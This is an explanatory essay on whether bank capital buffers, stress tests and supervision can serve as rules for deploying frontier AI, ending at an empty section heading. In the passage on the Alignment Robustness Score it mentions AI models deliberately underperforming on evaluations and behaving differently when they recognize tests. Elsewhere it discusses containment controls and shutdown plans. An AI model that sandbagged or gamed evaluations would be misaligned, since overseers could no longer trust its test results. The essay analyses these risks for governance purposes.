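# Can Bank Capital Buffers and Stress Tests Work as Rules for Deploying Frontier AI?

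## How bank capital rules, stress tests and model checks work

Bank regulators try to prevent bank failures, and to limit the damage when one happens, by making banks fund part of their business with their owners' money. They also test banks against bad economic scenarios and expect banks to check the mathematics behind their loss estimates. Several writers have proposed similar rules for AI developers, the companies that train and deploy frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). These proposals now have practical relevance because some parts of bank supervision are starting to appear in AI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies agreed with the White House in December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. Auditors need standards, and banking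 has spent a long time developing them for rare, large losses. But many bank rules require a loss distribution, which describes how probable each size of loss is over a given period, and banks estimate theirs from long records of loans that went bad. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI, so how much AI regulation can borrow from banking depends heavily on which bank rules can work without one.

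### Capital on the balance sheet

A bank might have assets of 100, mostly loans, and owe 92 to its depositors. The remaining 8 belongs to its owners and is the bank's capital. If borrowers default and the assets lose 5 in value, the bank has 95 left, so it can repay depositors in full and the owners' stake shrinks to 3. If the assets lose 10, the bank has only 90 left. The owners lose everything, and depositors are short by 2 unless somebody else pays.

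The bank lends out the owners' 8 along with the depositors' 92, so capital is not cash set aside. Capital protects depositors because the bank has no duty to pay it back. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer from the US Congress's research staff, describes common equity (shares plus retained profits) as the highest-quality capital for this reason, since a bank can write down its value when it takes losses. Regulators require a minimum so that the owners' money absorbs losses before the public's does. The public is exposed when a bank fails because governments insure deposits and central banks lend to banks in trouble.

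### Risk weights and the CET1 ratio

Eight units of capital would be generous for a bank that held only government bonds and thin for one that held only risky company loans. Regulators therefore multiply each asset by a factor for how risky the rules take it to be, and call the total risk-weighted assets. US rules give Treasury bonds a weight of 0%, most first mortgages on homes 50% and most company loans 100%. Suppose the example bank holds 20 in Treasury bonds, 40 in such mortgages and 40 in company loans. Its risk-weighted assets are:

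(0% × 20) + (50% × 40) + (100% × 40) = 60

The Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio is common equity divided by risk-weighted assets. If all the bank's capital is common equity, its ratio is 8 ÷ 60, or about 13.3%.

In addition to weights for unpaid loans, the international standards in the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* include amounts for market risk (falling prices of traded assets) and operational risk (roughly, losses from failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events). The Committee is a body of bank supervisors and central banks, and its standards have no legal force until national regulators write them into their own rules. With a supervisor's approval, a bank may calculate some of its weights with its own risk models (quantitative methods for estimating values or losses). Some of the formulas are based on value at risk, the loss that a bank has a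 stated probability of not exceeding, such as 99.9% over one year.

Regulators do not fully trust the results, so they have built in two checks. The first is a floor that stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would produce. In the Committee's worked example, a bank's preferred methods give 76 and the standard ones give 140, so the bank has to use 101.5. The second check is the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without risk weights. The Congressional Research Service calls it a backstop and cites mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis as an example of the problem it addresses. Banks favoured these securities partly because they earned more than other assets with the same weight, but the securities then lost far more than expected. The leverage ratio has an obvious defect, since it treats a Treasury bond like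 a subprime mortgage, but a bank can compute it without estimating how likely losses are.

### The Basel III stack

The current international standards, known as Basel III, were a response to the 2007–2009 financial crisis. They stack several requirements, each set as a percentage of risk-weighted assets.

A bank must hold a minimum of 4.5% in common equity and 8% in total capital. It can fill part of the gap between the two with weaker instruments, such as some preferred shares and long-dated debt that ranks behind deposits. The capital conservation buffer adds 2.5% on top of the minimum, all in common equity. A capital buffer in this sense is capital that a bank must normally hold but may run down under stress, though doing so has consequences.

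The countercyclical buffer varies between zero and 2.5%. National authorities raise it when they judge that credit is growing too fast and risk is building across the financial system, and they release it when that risk materializes. Under the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, they announce increases up to 12 months ahead, while cuts take effect immediately. The Congressional Research Service notes that US regulators have kept this buffer at zero since they created it.

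The last layer is a surcharge for the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the financial system. In the United States it runs from 1% to 4.5%, depending on the bank's score for systemic importance. The surcharge therefore varies with both the harm a failure would cause to others and the risks on the bank's own books.

A bank that dips into its buffers can keep lending but faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The conservation buffer has four equal bands. A bank must retain 40% of its earnings in the top band, 60% in the second, 80% in the third and 100% in the lowest. The Committee kept the limits mild near the top so that banks would not treat the top of the buffer as a new minimum. It also barred banks with depleted buffers from using forecasts of recovery to justify generous payouts.

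Under the US system of "prompt corrective action", a bank whose capital falls below the minimum must stop its capital distributions and submit a restoration plan within 45 days. It may grow only in line with an approved plan. It also needs permission from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures US deposits, before it makes acquisitions or enters new lines of business. In the most severe cases, the FDIC can take the bank over and sell or liquidate it.

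The example bank passes through all of these stages. Its only capital is common equity, so common equity must cover the whole 8% minimum, and the conservation buffer starts above 8%. The table leaves out the countercyclical buffer and the surcharge, and assumes all losses fall on company loans.

| Loss | Capital left | Risk-weighted assets | CET1 ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 60 | 13.3% | None |
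| 3 | 5 | 57 | 8.8% | In the buffer: the bank must retain 80% of earnings |
| 5 | 3 | 55 | 5.5% | Below the minimum: limits on payouts, growth and new business |
| 10 | −2 | 50 | Negative | Insolvent: depositors are short by 2 |

After a loss of 5, depositors can still be repaid in full, but the regulator has already stepped in. The trigger is a ratio that the bank calculates from its current accounts, so the restrictions can start without anyone predicting a crisis. Choosing the 8% and 2.5% figures and the weights does require prediction.

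Capital ratios are only one part of bank regulation, which writers on the subject usually divide into three "pillars". The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, traces this scheme to the Basel II agreement of 2004. Pillar 1 is the calculation of required capital, mainly by formula. Under Pillar 2, supervisors review how a bank manages its risks and can use their judgement to demand more capital than the formulas give. Pillar 3 requires banks to disclose their risks so that investors and other outsiders can react to them.

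### Stress tests, reverse stress tests and model risk

A stress test estimates how a given bad scenario would affect an institution. Capital ratios describe a bank's current condition, while the test estimates whether it would still have enough capital after a severe shock. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026) calls for scenarios that are severe but plausible. It allows scenarios with no historical precedent where new weaknesses have appeared or the data contain no serious crisis. For its 2026 test, the US Federal Reserve chose a severe global recession with particular strain in property and corporate debt. For large US banks, the results determine a "stress capital buffer" that replaces the conservation buffer. It equals losses in the test plus planned dividends, or 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, whichever is larger. If losses and dividends together come to 4% of risk-weighted assets,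 the buffer is 4%. Such a test does not require an estimate of how probable the recession is, but it does require risk models and data to estimate how many borrowers would default. Supervisors also run exploratory exercises to learn from scenarios, with no pass mark or automatic capital charge.

A reverse stress test starts from an outcome the bank could not survive, such as insolvency or running out of cash, and works back to scenarios that would produce it. The example bank would look for ways it could lose 8. This could happen if a fifth of its company loans defaulted and it recovered nothing, or if it lost a tenth of its company loans and a tenth of its mortgages in the same year. The second scenario might lead managers to ask whether the companies employ the homeowners. According to the Committee, the exercise is meant to expose weaknesses that threaten a bank's survival. The scenarios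 are useful even when no one can estimate their probabilities, but the exercise cannot determine how much capital a bank should hold.

Model risk guidance deals with errors in the estimates themselves. Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a risk model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which US regulators replaced in April 2026, traces it to errors in the risk model or to the use of a sound one for a purpose it does not fit. The main remedy is "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who can get a risk model changed. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a version of the same text, says that reviewers need the technical skill to find faults, the standing to get them fixed, and incentives, which are stronger when reviewers do not work for the team that built the risk model.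 Review continues after a risk model goes into use. Reviewers ask whether its design makes sense and monitor whether it still suits the bank's business. Once outcomes are available, they also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the risk model's estimates with what happened.

### How AI developers decide on deployment today

No comparable system governs the release of frontier AI. The decision rests largely with the developer, which typically follows its own frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Before release, the developer tests the AI model for such capabilities (such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks), sometimes with outside testers, and adds safeguards if the results cross a threshold in the framework. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate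 them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, but not to obtain a licence before release. In the United States, the federal approach has been mostly voluntary. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies committed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe the September 2026 White House accord as a set of voluntary commitments too, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". The dates set in December go somewhat further. The signatories are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. Those controls are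 meant to keep AI models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the December dates come with no automatic penalty for a bad finding.

### Three things "buffer" can mean for AI

People who propose "buffers" for frontier AI can have quite different things in mind.

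A *financial buffer* is money that a developer sets aside, or insurance it buys, to pay for harm its systems cause. This is the kind of buffer most like bank capital, but bank capital absorbs losses on the bank's own assets and so keeps the bank solvent, whereas much of the harm from an AI system would fall on outsiders. The buffer compensates them afterwards, where money can. It may also make the developer more careful, because its own money is at stake. Setting the buffer's size again requires a loss distribution, which is an estimate of how large the losses might be and how often they would occur.

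A *safeguard buffer* is spare strength in the protections around an AI model. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 10 tonnes may design it for 30. Similarly, a developer might use several independent safeguards so that the system stays safe if one fails, or require its safeguards to withstand attackers more skilled than any it expects. The developer then has to measure how well the safeguards withstand attack, which is hard but is a different problem from estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

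A *capability buffer* is a safety margin between an AI model's measured capability and the level its developer judges unacceptable without stronger protections. The developer can act well before tests show that level, because tests miss things and capabilities may grow between one test and the next. The code of practice under the EU AI Act already calls for such a margin. To set one, the developer needs a usable scale of capability and some idea of how far its tests can be wrong.

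A bank's 8 units of capital both absorb losses and measure how far the bank is from failure, because a bank fails when its capital runs out. An AI developer can have billions in the bank and an AI model very close to a dangerous capability, and setting aside more money would not move the model further from it. A bank can restore its capital by retaining profits for a few years, but a developer would have to restrict access, strengthen the safeguards or withhold the model to restore a capability buffer.

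## Proposals to apply bank-style rules to AI developers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), the most detailed proposal to copy bank capital rules for AI, adapts six parts of bank regulation and would tighten controls on an AI model as its risk scores worsen. Other proposals would require developers to hold a cash reserve, insure one another against catastrophes or admit government examiners to their offices. None of these proposals has been put into practice. Mehta's paper contains no experiments, and its figures, like those in the other proposals, are assumptions or illustrations.

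### Three scores for an AI model

Macro-prudential rules deal with dangers that build up across a whole financial system, which supervisors can miss if they look at one bank at a time. Mehta thinks AI policy has almost no equivalent. Each frontier safety framework covers only one developer's models, so nobody is responsible for noticing when a method of defeating one company's safeguards also works on its rivals'. His proposed system covers only AI that developers use internally, for research, testing and production. Developers often run their most capable models internally before release, and most product rules apply only at release.

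The first of the system's two layers is a reporting channel. Developers' own test teams, hired red-teamers, outside researchers and government testers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a standing group of specialists who are independent of the developer and have a response plan ready. For the United States, Mehta suggests two Commerce Department bodies as coordinators but notes that neither has the power to demand such reports.

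The second layer scores each AI model and ties the scores to restrictions. The first score, *Effective Compute-at-Risk* (ECAR), approximates how far the damage could spread if the AI model pursued aims its developer did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A is autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system seen in the sector so far. R is reach, also from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most widely deployed system. ECAR is the equivalent of risk-weighted assets. Mehta sets a small minimum for R above a certain level of capability, because a developer can quickly connect a sealed AI model to other systems. Without that minimum, a very capable model in a sealed test environment would have an ECAR near zero, since it has almost no reach.

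*Cumulative Red-Team Hours* (CRTH) measures how much expert testing an AI model has had. Each tester's hours count for more if the tester is independent and has deep access:

CRTH = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access

The access weight is 1.0 for a tester who can examine the AI model's internals, 0.7 for one who can train it further, 0.4 for one who can send it an unusually large number of queries and 0.2 for one with ordinary access. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. He also wants hours to count for more when the testers are more skilled, though the formula has no term for skill. Mehta would require larger buffers for an AI model with a low CRTH because people know little about it, but a high CRTH does not show that a model is safe.

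The third score, the *Alignment Robustness Score* (ARS), runs from 0 to 1 and has no explicit formula. It aggregates results from a standing set of hostile prompts and long tasks, and it is high when the AI model consistently refuses what it should refuse, follows policy and uses its tools with restraint. Mehta argues for independent testers with good access by citing research in which AI models deliberately underperformed on evaluations. Such behavior is just as much a problem for the ARS, because an AI model that recognizes the tests could score well and behave differently elsewhere.

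### The example of Model X

Mehta works through an imaginary AI model, Model X, which about 400 researchers use as an agent inside a large developer. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It has broad access to tools, keeps a memory and carries out long tasks, but it may not deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. It has few users, yet it writes to a pipeline that supplies code to production systems, so its reach is 0.15 and not close to zero. The point estimate is:

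3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵ weighted FLOP

The developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do with its tools. The assessor therefore gives autonomy a range of 0.55 to 0.85 and reach a range of 0.10 to 0.25, and the rules use the upper end of both:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵ weighted FLOP

The top tier in the example begins at 5 × 10²⁵, and Model X is in it because the developer has withheld information. If fuller disclosure confirmed the point estimate, the model would drop out of the tier, so the developer has a reason to disclose more. Banks face a similar incentive when a regulator applies a higher risk weight to assets it cannot assess.

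Testing looks thorough until the weights come in.

| Tester | Raw hours | Independence | Access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside red team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

In the example, the top tier requires 1,000 counted hours, so Model X is 412 hours short. Its ARS is 0.62, below the required 0.75, because it reliably refuses static hostile prompts but becomes less consistent on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

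The developer must then cut Model X off from all outside systems except those on an approved list, and suspend the agent's access to the code pipeline until an independent audit is complete. It may not add users or tools. It must also pay for a block of independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the tier, which also raises the CRTH.

These controls make Mehta's "buffer" a safeguard buffer. The rules require more protection and more testing, but they don't require developers to set aside money to compensate anyone, even though he speaks of developers "posting" larger buffers as if they were collateral.

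The scheme gives the developer a good incentive to grant outside testers full access. If both outside groups had it, the same 1,680 hours would count as 720, because the hired team's hours would rise from 196 to 280 and the institute's from 32 to 80. But the developer could also reach 1,000 weighted hours without any outsiders. At a weight of 0.3, its own team would need about 3,333 hours, roughly two people's work for a year, which a company that can train a frontier model can easily afford. Mehta suggests discounting hours spent repeating other testers' work, which would help. A separate minimum for independent hours would more directly prevent the developer from relying only on its own team.

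### What multiplying the scores assumes

A bank's risk weights also turn unlike things into one number, but they apply to amounts of money, and a mortgage of 40 is twice a mortgage of 20. Multiplying A by R assumes that autonomy and reach can be measured the same way, so that an agent scoring 0.8 is twice as autonomous as one scoring 0.4. Assessors could probably agree that one system is more autonomous than another, but the product depends on whether it is exactly twice as autonomous, which is much harder to agree on.

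Multiplying the factors also determines how they trade off. An AI model with autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.1 gets the same ECAR as one with autonomy of 0.1 and reach of 0.9, if their compute is equal. The first might be an agent that runs experiments for a few researchers almost unaided, and the second a simple chatbot with a very large number of users. Their failures would look quite different, and nothing in the formula shows that they would be equally bad. Doubling training compute also doubles the score, which treats expected damage as proportional to compute. These are assumptions about the size of losses, but the formula has no term for losses.

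Measuring A and R against the sector's leaders creates a further difficulty. Suppose a rival builds a system 50% more autonomous than the previous leader. Model X has not changed, but the top of its autonomy range falls from 0.85 to about 0.57, and its cautious ECAR falls to roughly 4.3 × 10²⁵, below the boundary for the top tier. Mehta regards it as an advantage that the scale moves with the sector, and it may be one when comparing developers at a single moment. But a regulator deciding whether a particular agent should be able to write to production systems would have to move the tier boundaries as well, or use a fixed scale.

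The numbers have no empirical source yet. Mehta calls every threshold and tier boundary in the example illustrative and expects a pilot to calibrate them. He proposes published tables for assigning A and R, so that any trained assessor would reach the same values. A regulator's standard weights similarly limit what banks can do with their own risk models. The tables would make the scores consistent, but making them accurate would also require evidence that systems with higher scores cause more harm.

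### Rules for the whole sector

Mehta adds two measures that go beyond individual AI models. The first is a tier for *systemically important AI institutions*, modelled on the surcharge for the largest banks. A developer would enter this tier if its failure or compromise would seriously affect the rest of the AI sector, because of its capabilities, its share of computing power or the number of other systems that depend on it. It would then face requirements that rise with its overall footprint, in addition to those for each AI model.

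The second is the *Capability Surge Index*, which tracks how fast total ECAR is growing across the developers in that tier, which dangerous-capability thresholds AI models have crossed, and how fast models are improving on standard agent tests. The coordinator would be expected to tighten controls everywhere when the index rises and relax them when progress slows. The authority would still make the decision but would have to explain it in public, as with the measure of excess credit that guides the countercyclical buffer. The authority could therefore choose not to act, as the unused US buffer shows.

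The relative scales are also a problem here, because the most autonomous system always scores 1, however autonomous it becomes. If the leading developer's system became much more autonomous, its A would stay at 1 and everyone else's would fall, so total ECAR could drop during the kind of surge the index should detect. The threshold crossings and agent tests would have to detect it instead.

Regulators release the bank buffer when losses arrive so that banks keep lending, whereas Mehta's controls would relax in a quiet period, when capabilities are growing slowly. Nobody would want to loosen them during an AI incident. He would relax them mainly because he thinks rules that visibly ease off are more likely to survive a change of government. That may be right, but the bank buffer has a different purpose.

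He sets out the whole transfer in six rows.

| Bank mechanism | Mehta's counterpart for AI | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital buffers | Testing and controls that scale with ECAR, CRTH and ARS | No full counterpart |
| Extra rules for systemically important banks | Strictest rules for systemically important AI institutions | The EU AI Act's category for models with systemic risk |
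| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten in capability surges | Nothing |
| Pillar 3 disclosure | Publication of compute use, safety results and incident counts | Partial duties under the EU AI Act; voluntary company reports |
| Living wills (plans for winding up a failed bank) | Plans for emergency shutdown and retirement of AI models | Partial company commitments |
| Central banks' technical staff | A government unit with machine-learning experts | AI institutes and offices in the UK, US and EU |

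The six rows don't include stress tests, although Mehta names them among the tools that strengthened banks after 2008. A government can apply the last three rows (requiring disclosure, demanding a shutdown plan and hiring engineers) without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. The first three need some measure of size or risk, and ECAR supplies much of it in Mehta's design.

Mehta would also have the coordinator look for links between developers, as bank regulators look for loans between banks. Developers may share training data, cloud providers, test suites or software tools, and staff move between them. An alert would go out if, for example, the same type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets an AI model past its safeguards) worked on two developers' models within one reporting period. Counting these cases requires shared reports and a common classification, but no loss distribution. Mehta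 accepts that the data do not exist yet and points out that bank regulators spent decades building the reporting systems behind their measures.

### A cash reserve based on revenue

A former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI has proposed something nearer to a financial buffer. Developers would hold a reserve in proportion to what they earn from tokens, the small units of text by which they charge customers. The percentage would depend on how capable the AI model is and how well outsiders can verify its behaviour:

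| Type of AI model | Evidence of safety | Reserve as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized, with restricted uses | Formal proofs cover more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% |
| General frontier model, audited | Standard evaluations and strong outside red-teaming; partial proofs | 5–10% |
| Highly capable and opaque | Reasoning that nobody can verify; few or no proofs | 20–35% or more |

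A developer with $10 billion a year in token revenue from an AI model in the last category would hold $2 billion to $3.5 billion in reserve. Moving the model to the middle category would free $1 billion to $3 billion. The hope is that investors would value developers with opaque models less, because the reserve would reduce their earnings. In-house safety researchers would also gain more influence. They are currently paid partly in their employer's shares, which gives them a financial interest in the growth they are supposed to restrain.

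The proposal favours a reserve over insurance for two reasons. Insurance and lawsuits pay after the harm, while a reserve is in place beforehand. And premiums would respond quickly to new evidence only if somebody made a market in AI risk, where plenty of insurers might want to buy protection but few people would want to sell it. The first reason is weaker than it looks, since a solvent insurer also holds money before a loss. The second is a real difficulty, but a reserve does not avoid it, because a regulator who sets the figure at 20% is also pricing the risk, with no more data than the insurer had.

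The percentages are illustrative and do not come from any record of AI losses. Revenue is also a poor measure of exposure. If a developer halves its prices and its customers use the same number of tokens, the reserve falls by half but the danger does not change. An AI model used only internally earns no token revenue and would need no reserve, though it may be the developer's most capable. The scale of proofs has a similar weakness. An AI model could have 80% of its outputs proved correct and cause all its damage through the other 20%, and the scheme's author accepts that formal verification is not the same as alignment.

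One reader objected that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, while people who worry about frontier AI mostly fear extinction and the loss of livelihoods. The proposer agreed that these harms matter more, but argued that money is the tangible part of the problem and probably the only lever policymakers have. He also doubted that the threat of fines would have the same effect, because companies would not voluntarily set money aside for future fines when doing so would lower their return on equity.

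That defence supports the reserve as an incentive, since a charge of 35% of revenue would hurt a developer whether or not the money could repair the harm. It does not show that the reserve resembles bank capital. The money would sit idle like a deposit against damage, and its level would not show how close an AI model was to causing any. Mehta's Model X is also a counterexample to the claim that money is policymakers' only tool, because its regulator restricts what the agent may do.

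### Shared liability, mutual insurers and catastrophe bonds

Several proposals would leave developers free to decide how to be careful but make them pay for catastrophes. The simplest is model legislation from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, summarized in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The rule would apply to events that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or that significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. The listed provisions do not require developers to hold a reserve or buy insurance, so victims would depend on what the developer could pay when the judgment came.

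*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for all the damage its AI model causes, the other developers should cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. If a model caused $100 billion of damage and its developer could pay only $40 billion, its competitors would owe the remaining $60 billion. If there were two competitors, one with twice the risk score of the other, they would pay $40 billion and $20 billion. Friedman would base the scores on factors such as compute, model size and revenue, and compares the method to the formulas the FDIC uses to set banks' deposit insurance premiums. He expects developers to monitor one another closely, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual insurer.

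This is a financial buffer spread over an industry, and it requires less estimation than a reserve does. The formula only has to rank developers and divide a known bill among them, so nobody has to predict how large the bill will be or how often one will arrive. But the money may not be there when it is needed, because a catastrophe big enough to ruin one developer could also lead investors to reassess the whole technology, reducing the value of all the others at the same time.

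A mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers, would collect money earlier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) argues for a narrow legal mandate that would lead the major developers to form a mutual, or to use a single specialized insurer, for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout works at a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) supports a similar mutual, with part of the risk passed on to investors. Trout would bar "pure captives", insurers that a single company owns and uses to insure itself. Money in a captive stays within the group, much like the cash reserve described above. Trout's case for insurance also depends on insurers inspecting their clients and setting conditions, which a company is unlikely to do strictly to itself.

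Investors would take on the risk through catastrophe bonds. Insurers already use these for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors hand over money, which a separate legal entity holds in safe assets. They receive high interest, and they lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that regulators could make such bonds a condition of a licence, with the interest tied to an independent index of each developer's safety practices. Its sums are easy to follow. They assume that investors will expect to lose 2% of their money a year and will want four to six times that on top, so developers pay:

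2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

Five developers paying about $10 million each could then support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. The 2% is an estimate for a kind of event with no historical record, and the multiple comes from natural-disaster bonds. The fund would also be small. The Future of Life Institute's bill would count property damage as catastrophic from $1 billion, twice the upper figure, and Friedman puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion. AI Frontiers calls the sum a floor and says the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even at that size, the bonds would be better able to cover a serious cyberattack than a pandemic. They could be more useful as a price signal, because investors with their own money at stake would show how they judge the risk if they refused to buy at plausible rates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that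 bonds cannot replace standard-setting, underwriting and auditing, and the safety index would depend on that work too.

### Examiners inside the company

Bank supervisors also read internal documents, question staff and use their judgement. Another group of proposals would apply this kind of supervision to AI developers without the formulas. Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the Wharton School, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that bank supervision offers the best framework for the most advanced AI developers. As quoted in *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile blog post, they suggest a supervisor funded by industry fees. Its leaders would need Senate confirmation and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily politics.

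In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills reduces supervision to two elements: broad powers to gather information and discretion in acting on it. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training an AI model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, sit in on meetings and ask for more information when something worried them. At first they might only spread good practice from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, order changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills argues that this suits a field in which the most serious risks are still speculative, because the government can tighten its requirements as it learns more.

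The most detailed proposal is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training an AI model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine how each developer behaves, while other federal specialists tested its AI models. Each developer would have to follow its own frontier safety framework, which would have to meet federal minimum standards. In an emergency, officials could halt development or deployment immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

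A companion piece, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, describes a fictional year at a developer called Unicorn AI. Ten to twelve examiners work there permanently, fewer than the 15 to 20 staff the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the eight largest US bank groups in 2014. The examiners see internal test results and records of who raised which concern with whom, and they know to ask why if an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two. Before Unicorn uses a new AI model internally, federal testers get 30 days with a version that lacks its usual safeguards. The company's own tests had put the model just below a threshold for cyberattack capability, but the federal testers, with better tools, find that it exceeds the threshold. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan. Internal deployment stops while Unicorn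 does the work, as its own framework requires.

The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how real examiners would perform, but it shows how supervision can enforce a capability buffer. A developer whose tests place an AI model just below a threshold has almost no margin for error, and an outside team with different tools can check whether the developer needs a larger one. Nobody in the story estimates the probability of a cyberattack. The regulator needs a threshold, a reliable test and the power to delay. The coverage rules depend on compute and spending, which a company can look up in its own records.

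Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint would not let the required level of safety fall below one already set, while Mehta would relax controls when progress slows. Ruling out reductions protects against lobbying, but it makes an early mistake hard to correct. The blueprint reduces that problem by allowing technical requirements to change if the public keeps the same margin of safety, and by ending the regime after nine years unless Congress renews it.

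The objections to supervision are that supervisors could fail at the job or misuse their power. Wills lists arbitrary decisions, deference to an industry that pays much better than the government, and hackers targeting the regulator's files. *Experts Everywhere* points to the failures of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic, which were all supervised, and doubts that officials can keep AI secrets from China. Mehta raises a less common worry, that a government could use safety reports to watch developers' capabilities, demand hidden access or punish companies it dislikes. He would keep AI models and user data out of the reports and give the law an expiry date. AI supervision would also depend much more on examiners' skill than bank supervision does, because bank examiners can check their impressions against a capital ratio, while AI examiners would have the developer's framework, the minimum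 standards and their own tests.

Some proposals modelled on financial regulation give private bodies a larger role. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals for licensed private verifiers and argues that developers should not choose who checks them. The policy writer Dean Ball has likened these proposals to bank supervision. Lawfare reports that in mid-2026 Google, and then the head of Google DeepMind, backed a federally supervised industry body modelled on the one that regulates US stockbrokers. Both approaches leave open what the examiners should measure.

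### Plans for shutting down an AI model

Large banks write living wills so that the authorities can close them without a panic or a bailout. Mehta proposes a similar plan, agreed in advance, for interrupting or retiring a dangerous AI model. Writing the plan would also be useful in itself. To plan the shutdown of Model X, its developer would have to list the production systems that depend on the code the model writes, and might discover that some of them could not run without it. It is better to learn this in advance, because learning it during an emergency would be a reason to leave Model X running.

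Mehta says companies have backtracked on this point. Earlier frameworks contained commitments to pause or halt, but Anthropic's 2026 rewrite replaced its commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. He sees this as a reason for a formal requirement.

AI developers may need a plan for their own failure as a company, like a bank's living will, as well as Mehta's plan for the failure of an AI model. Friedman warns that if a developer collapsed under its liabilities, its staff and important assets might go to less scrupulous owners, including foreign competitors. Those assets could include the trained AI model. An insolvency plan would have to settle who may buy the model, who guards it in the meantime and whether anyone should keep running it. Like a reverse stress test, such a plan starts by assuming the failure, so it doesn't require an estimate of how likely that failure is.

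### Where Mehta thinks the analogy breaks

Mehta gives his own list of ways AI differs from banking. The first is that no accounting identity links an AI model's capabilities. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so a false figure for one creates a mismatch with the others. If an assessor scores Model X's autonomy at 0.5 when it should be 0.7, none of the model's other scores will look wrong.

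There is also no market that continually reprices a developer's risk, as lenders do when they begin to distrust a bank. Catastrophe bonds might eventually supply a rough price, but it would depend on the same audits and tests as the regulator's scores. AI capabilities also change over weeks or quarters, while credit booms take years, so supervisors have less time to think. Mehta therefore shortens the measurement window and lets a single alarming test result tighten controls immediately. Finally, AI has no equivalent to a lender of last resort. A central bank can supply large amounts of cash during a financial panic, but no authority has a comparable tool to use once a misaligned AI system spreads, so more depends on the precautions taken beforehand.

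He then raises the harshest objection to his own proposal. The metrics are estimates built on estimates, the cycles may be too fast for careful judgement, and the US agency he has in mind shows little willingness to enforce rules. Ratios and tiers could look rigorous and falsely reassure everyone. He answers that he transfers the function of the bank rules, not their form, and that pilot exercises would be used to calibrate the metrics and, if necessary, disprove them.

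The exercises he proposes would test some parts of the system better than others. One team would stage an incident, such as an insider stealing from a developer's internal agent or an attack on its training software, and another would respond. Observers would record how quickly the report reached the right people, how long the intruder went unnoticed and whether the fixes were adopted. The exercises would be a fair test of the reporting channel, and with some additions they could show whether the network restrictions on Model X would contain an agent like it. They would not show that an ECAR of 6.4 × 10²⁵ is twice as dangerous as one of 3.2 × 10²⁵, or that the top tier should begin at 5 × 10²⁵, because a staged incident produces no real losses to compare with the score.

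## Where bank capital formulas need a loss distribution

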